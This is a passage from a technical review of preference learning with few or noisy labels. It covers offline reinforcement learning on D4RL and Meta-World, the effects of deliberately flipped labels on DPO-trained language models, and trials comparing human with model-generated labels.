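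Most of the experiments below use two public benchmarks, D4RL and Meta-World. D4RL includes recordings of simulated walking robots and robot hands, with returns scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. A "medium-replay" dataset contains the behavior of a partly trained policy recorded while it was learning, and a "medium-expert" dataset comes half from a partly trained policy and half from an expert. In Meta-World, a robot arm opens doors, pushes objects and does similar tasks.

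### Ten labels and a video model

VOTP, the method of Luu and colleagues, starts from ten labelled pairs and copies their labels to new pairs that look similar. A video model trained on clips of everyday human activity turns each segment into a vector. The method then computes an optimal-transport plan, which matches labelled segments with new ones so that the total difference between their vectors is as small as possible while using every segment equally.

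Suppose someone preferred A to B, and the new segments are C and D. If $\mu_{AC}$ is the weight that the plan puts on matching A with C, the evidence that C is better than D is

$$\mu_{AC}\,\mu_{BD} - \mu_{AD}\,\mu_{BC}$$

The first product is large if C resembles the winner and D the loser, and the second is large if the reverse is true. With weights of 0.4 on A-C and B-D and 0.1 on the other two matches, the result is 0.15. The maximum is 0.25, so the normalised score is 0.6. If all four weights are 0.25, the score is zero. VOTP adds up this evidence over all the labelled pairs and keeps a new pair only if its score passes a threshold, which ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 in the simulated tasks. It treats pairs below the threshold as ties and leaves them out of training.

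The next table gives the accuracy of these labels and the results of training on them. Accuracy excludes pairs that the scripted oracle marks as ties. The last four columns show normalised returns for the walking robots and success rates in percent for the arm, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Label accuracy | Ten labels only | With VOTP labels | With scripted labels | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
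| Hopper, medium-expert | 90.3% | 89.1 | 105.7 | 101.9 | 104.5 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 98.8% | 32.4 | 66.3 | 66.9 | 72.6 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 93.6% | 103.4 | 108.1 | 109.6 | 109.9 |
| Door-open | 93.1% | 36.8 | 84.0 | 90.4 | 79.2 |
| Drawer-open | 97.4% | 36.0 | 71.2 | 80.4 | 83.2 |
| Plate-slide | 95.2% | 15.2 | 57.6 | 62.4 | 56.0 |
| Sweep-into | 67.0% | 36.0 | 57.6 | 59.0 | 65.6 |

Six of the seven accuracies are above 90 percent, which is high for ten labels. The exception is sweep-into, where the arm has to sweep a puck into a hole and a third of the labels are wrong. The policy trained on those labels still did about as well as the one trained on scripted labels. On drawer-open, fewer than 3 percent of the labels are wrong, but the policy trained on them scored 9 points lower than the one trained on scripted labels. Success rates on these tasks often varied by 5 to 14 points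 between runs, so neither gap is strong evidence by itself, but there is no sign that return closely tracks label accuracy.

Using a reward model to produce extra labels is riskier when it has few labels to train on. SURF, an earlier method in the same comparison, trains a reward model on the ten labels and uses it to label more pairs. This raised the average success rate on the four arm tasks from 31 to 49 percent, but it lowered the return on the two hopper datasets, from 36.5 to 9.3 and from 89.1 to 65.5. Luu and colleagues think the reward model was reinforcing its own mistakes. VOTP avoids this problem because its video model never trains on the labels.

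Without model labels, a policy needed about 50 to 100 labels to match the true reward on the walking tasks, and around 1,000 on the arm tasks. Luu and colleagues also replaced the ten scripted labels with human ones, and the average over seven datasets fell only from 78.6 to 75.5. Most of the drop came from walker medium-expert, where the return fell from 108.1 to 90.8. The simulator still measured success by its own reward, so a policy that followed a different human preference would have scored lower.

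On a physical arm, a policy trained with the method and five human labels lifted a banana in eight of ten attempts, compared with five of ten for a policy whose reward model was trained on only the five labels. Ten attempts are too few to be sure of the difference.

### Choosing which model labels to trust

*LEASE* uses its own reward model to produce extra labels but filters them. For each dataset, it starts with the first 100 labels from a public set of 2,000. Crowdworkers supplied the labels for the walking tasks, and a scripted oracle supplied those for Adroit, a group of D4RL tasks in which a simulated hand turns a pen, opens a door or uses a hammer. None of the labels are ties.

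Three reward models predict the winner of each new pair. The method keeps the label if their average probability for the predicted winner is above one threshold and the standard deviation of their probabilities is below another. For walking, the first threshold is 0.85 and the second is 0.05 or 0.08, depending on the algorithm that trains the policy. If the probabilities are 0.90, 0.93 and 0.87, the method keeps the label because their mean is 0.90 and their standard deviation is 0.02. It discards the label if they are 0.99, 0.97 and 0.80, because their standard deviation is 0.085, even though their mean is higher, at 0.92. On the hand tasks the first threshold is 0.95, which would exclude both examples.

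Averaged over three Adroit datasets, 87.4 percent of labels were correct with both tests, 86.0 percent with the confidence test alone, 85.1 percent with the disagreement test alone, and 85.4 percent with neither. Most of the improvement appears only when the two tests are combined. The paper's text reports larger gains, of 2.8 to 6.9 percent per task, but these do not match its table.

A filter like this passes any mistake that all three models share, and a strict one also narrows the range of pairs that remain.

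The policies trained with two standard offline algorithms, conservative Q-learning (CQL) and implicit Q-learning (IQL), and earned these average returns:

| Tasks and algorithm | 2,000 labels | 100 labels | 100 labels plus filtered model labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, CQL | 64.5 | 59.4 | 64.4 |
| Walking, IQL | 77.9 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| Hand, CQL | 63.0 | 59.4 | 61.5 |
| Hand, IQL | 70.1 | 67.1 | 71.3 |

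In three of the four rows, the model labels recover at least half of what was lost by cutting 2,000 labels to 100. For walking with CQL, though, one of the six datasets accounts for 3.5 of the 5 points gained, and its return varied by 18 points between runs. The software used for the 2,000-label results also scored 62.8 there with only 100 labels, so part of the apparent gain may come from differences between the two programs.

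More labels sometimes made little or no difference. On one hopper dataset, raising the number of labels from 100 to 1,000 changed the return from 56.6 to 55.6. The same increase left the return at 43.3 for the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, and changed it from 103.3 to 103.6 on the door task. *LEASE* concludes that reward accuracy has little effect on performance in these environments.

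### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Choosing more informative pairs to label can also reduce the number of labels needed. Pace and colleagues counted how many scripted labels a policy needed to come within 20 points of the best return on a 100-point scale. They did this for random pairs of recordings, for pairs on which five reward models disagreed most, and for pairs of trajectories that promising policies produced in a learned simulation.

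| Environment | Random pairs | Most uncertain pairs | Simulated trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP | 32 | 30 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 105 | 66 | 49 |
| Four-room maze | 92 | 53 | 41 |
| Half-cheetah, random data | 108 | 71 | 50 |
| Sepsis simulator | not reached | 642 | 225 |

Star MDP is the five-state example from the theory, in which both recorded routes pass through the penalised state. Choosing questions about the recorded routes by uncertainty hardly helps there, but four questions are enough once the simulation includes a route around that state. In the sepsis simulator, a policy chooses antibiotics, ventilation and blood pressure drugs for patients with 1,440 possible combinations of symptoms, and the reward depends only on whether they survive. Simulated trajectories cut the number of labels needed there by almost two thirds.

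The scripted oracle gives this method an advantage that it might not have with human judges. The oracle can score an imagined patient exactly as it scores a recorded one, but a doctor would have to judge an invented medical history, which might contain changes that no real patient would show.

Poor recordings raise the number of labels needed. For the half-cheetah, random pairs took 108 labels to reach the target when the recordings came from a random policy, 63 when they came from a partly trained policy, and 47 when half came from an expert. Simulated trajectories took 50, 36 and 30. When Pace and colleagues fixed the budget at 30 labels, random pairs gave returns of 17, 43 and 57 on the same three datasets, and simulated trajectories gave 49, 69 and 80.

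Data from an optimal policy can also be a problem. In Star MDP, such a dataset repeats one route, so there are no different routes to compare. The learned models were most accurate on data of intermediate quality, where the recordings varied most. But the policies did best on data closer to optimal, because they depend on the models being accurate about the behaviour a good policy would produce.

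*OPRIDE* applies a similar idea without leaving the recordings. It trains several reward models and, for each, a value function $V$ that estimates the total future reward. It then asks about the two trajectories, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, that maximise

$$\big|\big(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)\big) - \big(V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2)\big)\big|$$

for two of the value functions, $i$ and $j$. If these give one trajectory values of 10 and 4 and another 9 and 3, they disagree by 6 about each, but both put the first ahead by 1. The expression is zero, and the question is not worth asking. If the second trajectory's values are 3 and 8, one function puts the first trajectory ahead by 7 and the other puts it behind by 4. The expression is then 11, and an answer would help to decide between them.

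The method also uses a form of pessimism, giving future reward much less weight where the value functions vary most, which limits the damage from overrated outcomes. A separate test kept this adjustment and compared ways of choosing questions, with ten scripted labels per task. The average score across seven Meta-World tasks was 58 with random questions, 57 with questions on which the reward models disagreed, and 83 with questions chosen using the expression above. Selection by disagreement was no better than random selection here, although it had reduced the number of labels needed in most of Pace and colleagues' environments. *OPRIDE* explains that selection by disagreement can waste questions on states that no good policy would visit.

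Ten labels are not always enough. On the hammer task, the score rose from 50 with ten labels to 76 with 20 and 80 with 100. On a task of pushing a coffee cup, it rose only from 57 with ten labels to 60 with 100.

### Human labels that contradict the reward

On two of the Adroit hand datasets, 60 and 55 percent of the human labels contradict the environment's reward. Someone who ignored the clips and chose at random would contradict it about half the time, so carelessness alone cannot raise the expected rate above 50 percent.

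In a small sample, luck could push the share of labels that contradict the reward above half. With 100 labels, coin tosses would produce at least 60 contradictions about 3 percent of the time, and at least 55 about 18 percent of the time. Sixty contradictions are therefore harder to attribute to luck, and suggest that people were judging something other than the reward. In the pen task, for example, they might have preferred a smooth, secure movement, while the reward measures how closely the pen matches a target position.

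People could also make a consistent mistake, such as misreading the camera angle or failing to notice the target. The reward may also be a poor guide to short clips. It takes only a few distinct values in these tasks, so many pairs may be close to a tie, and disagreeing with the reward on such a pair is weak evidence of poor judgement.

Telling these explanations apart would require several people to label the same pairs. If they agreed but still contradicted the reward where the difference in reward was large, they would share either a criterion or a mistake, and asking them for their reasons could show which. If they agreed no more often than chance, the labels would be mostly noise.

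How to interpret a low return depends on why people's labels disagree with the reward. If people were using a different criterion, a policy can get a low return because it learned what they wanted, and a model that copied their labels perfectly would have a label accuracy of 40 percent on the first dataset. If they were mistaken, the low return fairly measures how much their mistakes harmed the policy. *LEASE* avoids this question by using scripted labels for Adroit, so its accuracy of 87 percent measures agreement with the reward rather than with people.

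### Corrupted labels and wrong rewards

Some methods aim to tolerate wrong labels instead of detecting them. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) introduces SARA, a method that learns a representation of the preferred segments and rewards new behaviour for resembling it. If random errors reverse a quarter of the labels, the "preferred" group still resembles good behaviour more than the other group does. But if the labeller always prefers a showy, useless movement, SARA learns to reward that movement too.

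Extreme cases help show the most harm that bad labels can do. Labels that are wrong half the time, at random, contain no information about the reward, so training on them is roughly like training with no reward. Labels that are always wrong correspond to the true reward multiplied by −1. Luu and colleagues trained policies with IQL under these rewards, and also with a random number between 0 and 1 as the reward for each step. They also included behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions.

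| Dataset | Behaviour cloning | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 33.7 | 87.5 | 28.0 | 48.2 | 0.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 55.1 | 104.5 | 53.6 | 67.8 | 16.8 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 19.2 | 72.6 | 19.4 | 47.3 | 0.1 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 100.4 | 109.9 | 100.7 | 69.7 | 20.9 |
| Door-open | 57.5 | 79.2 | 59.6 | 52.0 | 39.0 |
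| Drawer-open | 61.5 | 83.2 | 61.0 | 59.8 | 46.8 |
| Plate-slide | 39.1 | 56.0 | 38.4 | 34.0 | 24.0 |
| Sweep-into | 49.3 | 65.6 | 46.6 | 48.8 | 27.0 |

The zero-reward results are close to behaviour cloning because of how IQL weights recorded actions. It trains the policy to copy them, with more weight on those that seem to lead to more reward than usual. The weight is $e^{\beta A}$, where $A$ is the estimated advantage of the action and $\beta$ is a constant. If every reward is zero, every advantage is zero and every weight is 1, so IQL copies all the recorded actions equally. On walker medium-expert, half of the data comes from an expert, and copying the data is enough to score 100.

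A random reward beats a zero reward on three of the walking datasets, probably because it averages 0.5 per step and an episode ends when the robot falls. Staying upright therefore earns more total reward.

Wrong rewards can lead to worse performance than no reward. On the four arm tasks, the average success rate was 71 percent with the true reward, 51 percent with zero reward and 34 percent with the negated reward. It was 31 percent with a reward model trained on only ten correct labels, presumably because so few examples led the model to assign confident but wrong rewards to most of the recordings.

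### Why wrong rewards can produce good policies

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that offline algorithms often learn good policies from zero, random or negated rewards. They tested five algorithms on datasets from D4RL and Meta-World. On some datasets, these policies did better than behaviour cloning, so copying the behaviour in the data does not fully explain their performance.

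Li and colleagues attribute the result to pessimism combined with the way people collect data. A pessimistic algorithm treats anything outside the data as the worst case. Even when the reward is zero everywhere, it therefore has an incentive to avoid actions that lead out of the data, including those that do so only many steps later. They call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct.

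Recordings of a walking robot that starts to lean might contain one action that restores its balance and another that ends in a fall, after which the recording stops. If the reward is always zero and the algorithm gives any situation beyond the data a value of −10, regaining balance is worth 0, because the robot can continue along recorded paths, while falling is worth nearly −10. The algorithm therefore learns to stay upright without being rewarded for it. Behaviour cloning would copy both actions as often as they occur in the recordings.

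The data have to be of the right kind for this to work. Let $\Pi_D$ be the set of policies that stay within the recordings from start to finish, and let $J(\pi)$ be the true return of a policy. If pessimism is strong enough, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ belongs to $\Pi_D$ whatever the reward, so its shortfall from the best policy $\pi^*$ is at most

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \ \le\ \max_{\pi \in \Pi_D} \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)\big]$$

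The right side of the bound does not include the reward used in training. If the best policy earns 100 and every policy that stays within the data earns at least 90, even the worst possible labels reduce the return by at most 10 points. If some policy that stays within the data earns 0, the bound allows a loss of all 100 points.

This inequality is a simplified version of Li and colleagues' theorem, whose condition is less strict. Their theorem covers a set of possible wrong rewards and requires only that the policies those rewards would select be good. Benchmark data often come close to meeting such a condition because many recordings come from competent policies, which leave few bad paths to follow. In walking tasks, a fall also ends the run, so good runs last longer and the long paths through the data are mostly good.

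The pessimism must also outweigh the wrong reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each step upright, so the negated reward is −1, and each later step counts 1 percent less than the one before. Staying upright forever is then worth −100. The algorithm still learns to stay upright if it values a fall below −100, but if it treats a fall as an end worth 0, the best choice is to fall at once. The second case probably explains the scores near zero for hopper and walker medium-replay in the table above, where the recordings contain many falls. The survival instinct depends on the algorithm and the dataset, and Luu and colleagues' results with negated rewards show that it can fail completely.

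### Tasks that can reveal bad labels

A good return is therefore weak evidence of good labels unless a policy trained on bad labels would have failed. On walker medium-expert, VOTP's labels led to a return of 108.1, or 98 percent of the return with the true reward. But a zero reward achieved 92 percent. A better measure is how much of the difference between the two the labels recover:

$$\frac{\text{return with model labels} - \text{return with zero reward}}{\text{return with true reward} - \text{return with zero reward}}$$

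For walker medium-expert this is $(108.1 - 100.7)/(109.9 - 100.7)$, or 80 percent. Even that figure is unreliable, because the whole difference is 9 points and the zero-reward result varied by almost 8 between runs. The medium-replay datasets are much more useful because the difference is larger, at 53 points for walker and 60 for hopper. VOTP's labels recovered 88 percent of it for walker and all of it for hopper, although for hopper VOTP started from ten human labels.

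The same check casts doubt on some of the results from *LEASE*. Its IQL policy scored 55.9 on hopper medium-expert, and Luu and colleagues got 53.6 on the same dataset with every reward set to zero. The two groups used different software, so the comparison is rough, but the 100 labels and the model-generated labels added to them may have contributed almost nothing to that score. The datasets on which 1,000 labels did no better than 100 are equally poor tests of label quality.

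*OPRIDE* changes the data to make the survival instinct less helpful. According to the paper, all of the data in Li and colleagues' Meta-World experiments came from perturbed versions of a scripted policy that can do the task. Such data make up only 5 percent of *OPRIDE*'s datasets, so a policy can stay within the recorded data and still fail. On the sweeping task, zero, random and negated rewards scored between 25 and 29, compared with 79 for a reward learned from ten well-chosen labels. On the coffee-cup task, no wrong reward scored above 8, compared with 59 for the learned reward.

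The change did not work for every task. In the soccer task, the negated reward scored 44.0 and the ten labels 45.4, so a high score there does not show that the labels were useful. For pushing an object, zero reward scored 57.5 and the ten labels 59.1. But *OPRIDE* elsewhere reports 1.2 for behaviour cloning on that task, and IQL with zero reward should be equivalent to behaviour cloning. Either the 57.5 or the 1.2 probably comes from a different set-up.

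Recordings from a random policy are another good test, because a learned policy that stays close to them earns little reward. On Pace and colleagues' random half-cheetah data, the return with 30 labels ranged from 17 to 49, depending only on which questions the oracle had answered.

A task that passes this test can still be insensitive to moderate errors in the labels. On sweep-into, training with zero reward leaves 19 points to gain. Training on VOTP's labels, a third of which were wrong, recovered 58 percent of those points, and training on scripted labels for the same pairs recovered only 65 percent.

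## Language models trained on deliberately corrupted labels

No simulator can compute the true quality of a chat answer, so experiments on language models need a substitute for the known reward. Some researchers use a strong reward model to define the better response in every pair, and others treat the labels in a public dataset as correct. Both then reverse a chosen share of the labels, train a policy on the corrupted data, and repeat with a larger share.

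### Three kinds of noise at matched rates

Gao and colleagues published an early experiment of this type in 2024. Their policy was T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter language model that they had already trained on good examples of Reddit post summaries and helpful chat replies. An 11-billion-parameter reward model served as the preference oracle. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight responses, which the researchers grouped at random into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with a controlled amount of error and trained the policy on them with DPO.

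The errors came from one of three sources:

- Random noise reverses each correct label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise picks the better response with probability $\sigma(\Delta/\gamma)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the oracle's two scores. A higher temperature $\gamma$ produces more errors.
- Gaussian noise adds a separate, normally distributed error to each score and then picks the response with the higher total.

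Gao and colleagues tuned each source to produce noise rates from 5 to 50 percent, so they could compare the three kinds of noise at the same rate. They measured the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the oracle scored the trained policy's response above the initial policy's. A win rate of 50 percent means the training made no difference.

Adding ten percentage points of label noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30 percent, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40 percent. Training still helped slightly at 45 percent noise, but at 50 percent it made the policy worse than the initial one. DPO changes the policy to fit the labels even when they carry no information.

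The theory of random flips helps explain why the losses accelerate. The number of labels needed grows as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ with the flip rate $\varepsilon$, so 100,000 labels are equivalent to 64,000 clean ones at 10 percent noise, but only 4,000 at 40 percent and 1,000 at 45 percent. Extra labels usually bring diminishing returns, so a policy can lose the first third of its effective data with little effect on its performance, but losing the last few thousand labels does more harm.

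Some of this noise is ordinary disagreement rather than error. When $\gamma = 1$, stochastic labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as DPO assumes, so a policy trained on them is not learning from faulty data. Interpolation between the temperatures that Gao and colleagues list suggests that these labels would still contradict the oracle's scores about 21 percent of the time for summaries and 29 percent for chat.

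The design also favours the policy because all the compared responses came from the initial policy, so the data covered its usual behaviour well. Developers who reuse a public dataset of other models' responses may see more harm at the same noise rate.

### Later experiments with flipped labels

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, reversed labels at random in Anthropic HH, a set of about 170,000 chat comparisons. They trained Pythia-2.8B and measured its accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the policy's implied score was higher for the labelled winner. Accuracy fell from 63.6 percent with no added flips to 55.2 percent when they flipped 40 percent of the labels. The policy's win rate against the dataset's preferred answers, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 54.4 to 49.0 percent. In a film-review task, flips slowed the policy's movement away from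 the reference model, as expected if flips shrink the score differences that DPO aims for.

The damage was much smaller in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024). A small model, PaLM 2-XS, learned to list the steps towards everyday goals, such as seeing a film. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, labelled about 60,000 pairs of plans and later compared the trained policy's plans with its own. Reversing 30 percent of the labels lowered DPO's win rate only from 83.2 to 79.6 percent. The researchers ran each setting once and kept whichever of the policy's last four saved versions the same judge rated best. This may have hidden some of the damage, because it favours a version saved before the policy had fitted many wrong labels.

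Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of simpler questions about a model's attitudes, with ten runs at each noise rate from 0 to 50 percent. On the set where the model tolerated more noise, its internal representations of the two kinds of question were 18.3 units apart on average, compared with 5.1 on the other set. A version of the model already trained to follow instructions separated the questions more widely and tolerated more noise, while a smaller model separated them less and tolerated less noise.

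Xu and colleagues chose which labels to reverse according to the content of each pair. Their flipping rule, a logistic model, gave each pair a flip probability based on features such as the lengths of the responses and how predictable they were. The researchers reversed every label with a probability above 0.8, and adjusted the rule until it selected the desired share of the data. They used two datasets, UltraFeedback and HH_Golden. In HH_Golden, the preferred and rejected responses are easy to tell apart because they come from clearly different sources.

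The next table gives the results for ordinary DPO. Numbers in a row follow the order of the noise rates.

| Experiment | Policy and data | Added errors | Result with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | T5-Large, summaries and chat | Random, stochastic or Gaussian, 5–50% | Win rate falls slowly below 30% noise and steeply above 40% |
| Wu and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B, Anthropic HH | Random, 0, 10, 20, 30, 40% | Accuracy 63.6, 62.3, 61.3, 58.5, 55.2% |
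| *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* | PaLM 2-XS, everyday plans | Random, 0, 10, 20, 30% | Win rate 83.2, 83.0, 81.5, 79.6% |
| Im and Li | Llama-3.1-8B, questions about attitudes | Random or stochastic, 0–50% | Accuracy holds at first, then falls almost linearly |
| Xu and colleagues | Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | By content, 0, 10, 20, 30, 40% | Accuracy 98.9, 93.5, 83.5, 73.3, 58.6% |
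| Xu and colleagues | Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | By content, 10, 20, 30, 40% | Accuracy 61.8, 58.6, 55.4, 51.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | By content, 20, 40% | Accuracy 73.9, 65.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | By content, 20, 40% | Accuracy 71.4, 62.1% |

The experiments agree most closely that performance falls faster as label noise increases. With random flips, the accuracy of Wu and colleagues' policy fell by 1.4 points as noise rose from 0 to 10 percent, and by 3.3 points as it rose from 30 to 40 percent. The win rate in the planning task also fell faster at higher noise levels. For Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback, however, each step from 10 percent upwards lowered performance by a similar 3 to 4 points.

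The size of the loss varies across experiments. Xu and colleagues repeat the best-known figure from 2024, that ten more points of noise can lower the win rate by 30 points. That figure applies only above 40 percent noise, which is at or beyond the top of the range that Gao and colleagues compiled for real labels. In the planning task, 30 points of noise caused a loss of less than 4 points.

### Accuracy and win rate can diverge

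A policy that orders pairs less accurately does not always write worse responses. When the share of flipped labels in UltraFeedback rose from 10 to 40 percent, Pythia-1B's accuracy fell from 61.8 to 51.9 percent, but its win rate against the initial policy, as judged by the language model DeepSeek-V3, rose from 60.1 to 64.4 percent. On HH_Golden, flipping 10 percent of the labels left accuracy at 93.5 percent but cut the win rate from 87.0 to 34.1 percent. Xu and colleagues attribute the HH_Golden result to overfitting, which they consider worse when the two responses in each pair come from different sources.

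These results also limit the finding that DPO helps even with very noisy labels, because preference training made Mistral-7B worse. The model won only 45.8 percent of comparisons with its initial version after training with 20 percent of the labels reversed, and 35.4 percent after training with 40 percent reversed.

### Errors already in the labels

A noise rate of zero usually means that the researchers added no errors, but the original labels may still contain many. Im and Li cite an estimate that 25 to 30 percent of the labels in Anthropic's chat comparisons are noisy, and they chose other data partly for that reason. If a quarter of the labels are already wrong, reversing 10 percent at random raises the noise rate to 30 percent, and reversing 40 percent raises it to 45, so a curve plotted from 0 to 40 percent would actually cover 25 to 45.

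The test labels have the same problem, which makes the damage look smaller. Suppose a quarter of the test labels are wrong, independently of the policy's mistakes. A policy that orders 77 percent of pairs correctly would then score about 64 percent against those labels, and one that orders 60 percent correctly would score 55 percent. Under that assumption, the 8-point loss that Wu and colleagues measured corresponds to a true loss of about 17 points.

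The same group concludes that some of the original labels were already wrong. Its method, Dr. DPO, gives less weight to pairs whose labels are unlikely under the policy, and it raised accuracy from 63.6 to 66.2 percent even when no labels had been deliberately flipped. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because a change to the loss can also improve training in other ways.

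When a model defines the correct labels, labels with zero noise agree with that model but not necessarily with human judges. PaLM 2-L, the labeller in the planning task, matched human choices on 81.3 percent of 861 pairs in a separate check.

### Regularization and confidence filtering

Gao and colleagues tried larger values of $\beta$, which penalize the policy more heavily for moving away from the reference model. This did not generally reduce the harm from noise, and for summaries it sometimes lowered the win rate. A stronger penalty limits what the policy learns from correct labels as well as from wrong ones. More dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, lowered the win rate considerably. In the film-review task, Wu and colleagues found that a smaller $\beta$ could not make up for flipping 40 percent of the labels.

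Filtering worked better for some kinds of noise. Gao and colleagues computed the oracle's confidence, $\sigma(|\Delta|)$, for each pair and discarded pairs below a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 removed more than half of the data but improved the win rate at every rate of stochastic and Gaussian noise. It did not help with random noise. A threshold of 0.99 lowered the win rate for all three kinds because too few pairs remained.

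The difference arises because stochastic and Gaussian noise mislabel pairs more often when their scores are close. At the settings that give 30 percent noise on summaries, a pair whose scores differ by only 0.2 has about a 47 percent chance of a wrong label under stochastic noise and 48 percent under Gaussian noise. If the scores differ by 3, the chances fall to 15 and 23 percent. A threshold of 0.8 keeps only pairs whose scores differ by at least 1.39, so it removes many of the least reliable labels. Random noise reverses 30 percent of labels at any score difference, so the threshold does not lower the error rate.

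This test gives the filter an unrealistic advantage, because the confidence comes from the same reward model that defines the correct labels. Anyone with access to those scores could correct every wrong label. A developer has to rely on a preference model's own confidence, which may be high when the model is wrong. The filter in *LEASE* used this kind of confidence in simulated control tasks and raised the share of correct labels only slightly.

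A different filter can find random flips by checking whether the recorded label is plausible. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) alternates between training the policy and discarding the pairs with the largest loss. A large loss means that the policy gives the recorded label a low probability, which is more likely if the label is wrong. The ordinary DPO loss is poorly suited to this filtering. If 30 percent of labels are flipped and people split 60 to 40 on the pairs, correct labels are sure to have lower losses than reversed ones only once the policy's predicted probabilities are within 4 percentage points of their final values. ROPO therefore changes the loss to reduce the influence of labels to which the policy gives a very low probability. With 40 percent of labels reversed at random, ROPO's win rate fell by at most 4 percent on Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

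Dr. DPO reduces the weight of doubtful pairs instead of discarding them. At its default setting, each pair's weight is proportional to the probability that the policy gives to the recorded winner, so a pair with a probability of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with 0.1. Its accuracy still fell from 66.2 to 58.8 percent as the share of flipped labels rose to 40 percent. That is a loss of 7.4 points, compared with 8.4 for DPO, so most of its advantage over DPO was already present without added flips.

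The same is true of soft labels, which record how strongly the labeller prefers a response. The method in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* multiplies the policy's score difference by $2\hat p - 1$, where $\hat p$ is the labeller's probability for the winner. This factor is 0.9 at $\hat p = 0.95$ but 0.1 at $\hat p = 0.55$, so near ties have little influence. The method beat DPO at every noise rate, but its win rate fell from 85.5 to 81.1 percent as the share of flipped labels rose to 30 percent, a slightly larger drop than DPO's.

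Wang and colleagues report that their corrected loss, derived for a uniform flip rate, outperforms earlier robust methods on several datasets and model families.

### Whether the kind of error matters

At equal noise rates, Gao and colleagues found no significant difference in win rate between random, stochastic and Gaussian noise. They concluded that the amount of noise, not its kind, determines the outcome. Im and Li also found similar curves for random and stochastic errors. This is a little surprising, because errors on near ties should do less harm than errors on clear cases. With five to ten runs per setting, the 2024 experiment could have missed a small difference.

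The conclusion applies only to errors unrelated to recognisable features of a response. Stochastic and Gaussian errors depend on the margin, but they do not favour long answers, confident answers or answers from a particular model. Gao and colleagues represent an imperfect reward model with Gaussian noise, drawing a new error for each response, so a long answer is as likely to lose points as to gain them. A real reward model that overrates length will overrate long answers consistently.

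The content-based flips of Xu and colleagues are closer to a systematic error, because the rule reverses every label on a recognisable kind of pair. A policy could learn that reversal as if it were part of people's preferences. If it did so perfectly on HH_Golden, its accuracy on clean test pairs would be 89, 79, 70 and 60 percent at the four noise rates, compared with measured values of 94, 84, 73 and 59 percent. The policy probably did learn much of the rule, because each model saw the training data only once and had little opportunity to memorise individual flips.

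Random flips would probably have done less damage on such easy data. Pythia-1B ordered 99 percent of the pairs correctly without added flips, and Im and Li's results suggest that a policy can tolerate a lot of random noise when the two kinds of answer are so distinct. However, Xu and colleagues' main results do not include random flips on the same data, so this comparison across studies is indirect.

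The remedies also perform differently when the errors follow a rule. With Mistral-7B and content-based flips, ROPO's win rate dropped from 54.3 percent at a 20 percent noise rate to 36.4 percent at 40 percent. The two papers use different test procedures, but such a result is to be expected, because a policy that has learned the rule no longer assigns a low probability to the reversed labels, so filtering out or down-weighting improbable labels will not catch them. FA-DPO, which tries to learn the flipping rule, kept its accuracy at 98.8 percent on HH_Golden with 40 percent of labels reversed, even though the researchers deliberately limited it to estimating flips from response lengths while the true rule also used other features.

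None of these experiments compares random label flips with a consistent bias towards one kind of response at the same error rate. Suppose, for example, that the better answer is also the longer one in 60 of 100 pairs. Reversing 20 percent of the labels at random would make the longer answer the recorded winner in about 56 pairs. A judge biased towards length could produce the same error rate by getting 20 of the other 40 pairs wrong, which would make the longer answer the recorded winner in 80 pairs. Training on the second dataset would reward long answers much more strongly.

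The choice of evaluator would determine whether such an experiment revealed the harm. In both the 2024 study and the planning task, the model that defined the correct labels also judged the trained policy. If that model overrated long answers, a policy that had learned to write them would have a higher win rate.

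## Trials that replace human labels with model labels

Researchers can test model labels directly by training one policy on human labels and another on model labels, then comparing what the two policies produce. The label errors in such a trial come from a real preference model. The comparison measures the effect of the labels only if the two training sets are otherwise the same, but most trials also change the prompts or the responses.

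In an early trial, *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) took existing sets of human comparisons and had a large language model, PaLM 2 L, relabel the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the model labels, then used each to train a policy, a much smaller language model. Human raters preferred the policy trained on model labels to the initial policy 71 percent of the time for summaries and 63 percent for helpful conversation. With human labels, the figures were 73 and 64 percent. When raters compared the two trained policies directly, they preferred the one trained on model labels 50 percent of the time for summaries and 52 percent for conversation. In a separate test, raters judged 88 percent of responses from the policy trained on model labels harmless, against 76 percent for the policy trained on human labels.

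This was online training, so the result may not carry over to a fixed dataset. The labels also differed in form, since the model labels recorded how strongly the labeller preferred a response, such as 0.6 to 0.4, and the human labels recorded only the winner. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, still cites the trial as evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue.

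### Human and synthetic data at equal cost

Lee and colleagues compared human and model labels on the same pairs, although they estimated that model labels cost less than a tenth as much. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the two at equal budgets. It prices a human-labelled pair at \$1.30 and a synthetic pair at 1.0 cent for helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summarization.

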